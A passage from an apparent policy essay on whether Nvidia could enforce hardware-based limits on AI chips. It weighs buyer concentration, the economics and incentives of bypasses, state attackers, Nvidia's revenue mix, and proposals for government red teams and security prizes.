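A few companies buy a large share of Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or about $15 billion, and that three accounted for 44% over six months. These customers may not use the chips themselves. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2* explains that Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and firms that build servers for others.

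The users are more varied. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, provided $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The other $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. That group's share was 31% a year earlier and 52% in early 2024, according to a table Nvidia published, so purchases have not become steadily more or less concentrated.

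The number of buyers matters less if a rule covers only the most advanced AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that only a handful of developers work at that level, typically with more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. A regulator could identify all of them and visit their data centres, which nobody could do with GeForce owners. High-end AI chips are also rare enough to track, making up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023.

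Large buyers also have more to spend on a bypass and more power over Nvidia. Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. A bypass worth only $100 per GPU would be worth $200 million across those GPUs. AWS would be unlikely to risk its supply and reputation for that, but threatening AWS would also be much harder for Nvidia than sending Sakura a letter was.

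The high value of each chip mostly makes enforcement harder. Suppose a smuggling network has 5,000 AI chips, each worth $30,000 if it works and nothing if it is locked. The network can develop a bypass for $20 million and apply it for $1,000 per chip. These figures are assumed. The bypass would be profitable for anyone with more than about 690 chips, and this network would gain $125 million. To deter it, the chipmaker would have to raise the development cost above $145 million or make each chip nearly as expensive to unlock as to buy.

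The gain has an upper limit, since nobody should pay more for a bypass than it would cost to get the same computing power another way, such as by renting similar chips abroad. But a government that wants to use computing power in secret may have no good alternative. In Petrie's example, an attacker with $1 billion and 10,000 chips could spend up to $100,000 on each chip.

A high price helps enforcement in two smaller ways. It makes tampering riskier, since a 10% chance of ruining the hardware costs the tamperer $20 on average for a $200 mining card, but $3,000 for a $30,000 chip. It also lets chipmakers afford better protection. Adding $50 of security hardware would raise the price of a $329 gaming card by 15%, but that of a $30,000 chip by less than 0.2%.

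Dependence on updates helps enforce limits on the companies that are easiest to regulate. Cloud providers need security fixes and support for new software, and they increasingly buy complete systems. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, describes how networking, power, cooling and software now affect a system's performance along with the GPUs. A company that depends on Nvidia for all of those parts would lose a lot if Nvidia withdrew its support.

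Someone with smuggled chips may be content to run the same software for years, as miners were. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date, so owners could not refuse to fix a known flaw. This would deal with mistaken releases like driver 470.05. But it would also make every data centre dependent on Nvidia's next update, and it would work only as long as nobody could bypass the module.

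The biggest difference from the commercial cases is that the attacker can be a state, which weakens enforcement in nearly every way. A state can keep chips in a guarded building and open as many as it likes for study, and its own courts won't punish it. In the formula, *p* × *F* is then close to zero and *D* can be very large.

A state would also keep a successful bypass secret. Secrecy would stop the bypass from spreading to other owners the way the mining software did, but Nvidia might never learn about the flaw. By contrast, NBMiner's partial bypass of the mining limiter in 2021 was public within days.

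### Which restrictions Nvidia would still defend

Nvidia's revenue has shifted heavily towards data centres since it limited mining. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, gaming brought in $12.5 billion, about 46% of its revenue. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported.

Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately. It is now part of "edge computing", along with workstations, robotics and cars, according to PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming*. The segment's quarterly revenue was $8.2 billion, so gaming made up at most 7% of Nvidia's total. In the same quarter of 2025, the gaming revenue reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* was about three quarters of what Nvidia now counts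 as edge revenue for that period. If the proportion has stayed the same, gaming now brings in about $6 billion a quarter, or 5% of total revenue.

This gives Nvidia a much stronger reason to defend limits that keep AI customers away from GeForce cards. If the customers behind 1% of its data-centre revenue switched to GeForce cards that cost a fifth as much, Nvidia would lose about $860 million a quarter, whereas its mining cards earned $550 million in their best year.

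However, the ban on GeForce cards in data centres probably protects only part of the $107.6 billion. A hyperscaler that trains large models needs fast links between GPUs and far more memory than a gaming card has, so it would keep buying data-centre chips even without a ban. Smaller clouds, companies and universities that run modest models might switch to GeForce cards, but they spend enough for Nvidia to keep the ban and its limits on how those cards share data and do AI arithmetic.

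Nvidia has less reason to defend the others. It could remove the cap on video encoding without a visible effect on its accounts. If mining on GPUs became profitable again, Nvidia might still want to keep cards for gamers, but the income from a separate line of mining cards would hardly matter. Virtual GPU licences are different because the licensing system already exists and the licences cost Nvidia little to enforce.

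A rule that reduced AI chip sales would affect the business Nvidia now depends on, and no other customers could replace the large AI developers as gamers replaced miners in 2021. Nvidia's commitments to future purchases from suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer, so a rule that suddenly cut demand could leave it paying for parts it couldn't use.

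China is a partial exception. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026), so a control that stopped chips from working in China would not reduce the sales it expects there. Such a control might even help reopen the Chinese market. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cautions that governments might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing export controls, and would probably want other safeguards.

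### One company's choices

These seven restrictions are a poor basis for predicting what Nvidia would do under a legal duty, because the sample is small and Nvidia chose to impose all of them.

Because Nvidia chose these restrictions itself, they make it look more willing to limit its chips than it would be if someone else chose the limits. It presumably considered other restrictions and rejected those that would have cost too much or annoyed important customers, and the public never heard of them.

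These cases probably understate how well a chipmaker could restrict the use of its chips, because a company that faced large fines if its chips could be unlocked would spend more on security than these restrictions were worth to Nvidia.

Nvidia's record on export controls is more relevant, because there the government chose the limits. Nvidia did what the rules required and no more, as most companies would. If a law required a location check but didn't specify how well it had to resist tampering, Nvidia would have little reason to go beyond the minimum. But the export rules only required Nvidia to sell slower chips, not to keep a limit working for years against an owner trying to remove it.

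The technical weaknesses in these cases, such as signing the wrong file or leaving disabled hardware in the chip, don't depend on Nvidia's motives. A chipmaker acting under a legal duty would face them too, although it would have more reason to plan for them.

CNAS recommends directly testing how well a chip can resist a capable attacker, which more case studies of commercial limits would not settle. It proposes government teams that try to break the mechanisms and a public prize for anyone who finds flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips. A prize would attract people who had no reason to attack a 170HX in 2022. It would miss attackers who could earn more by keeping a flaw secret, so a year without a winner would be encouraging but would not prove that a chip was secure.
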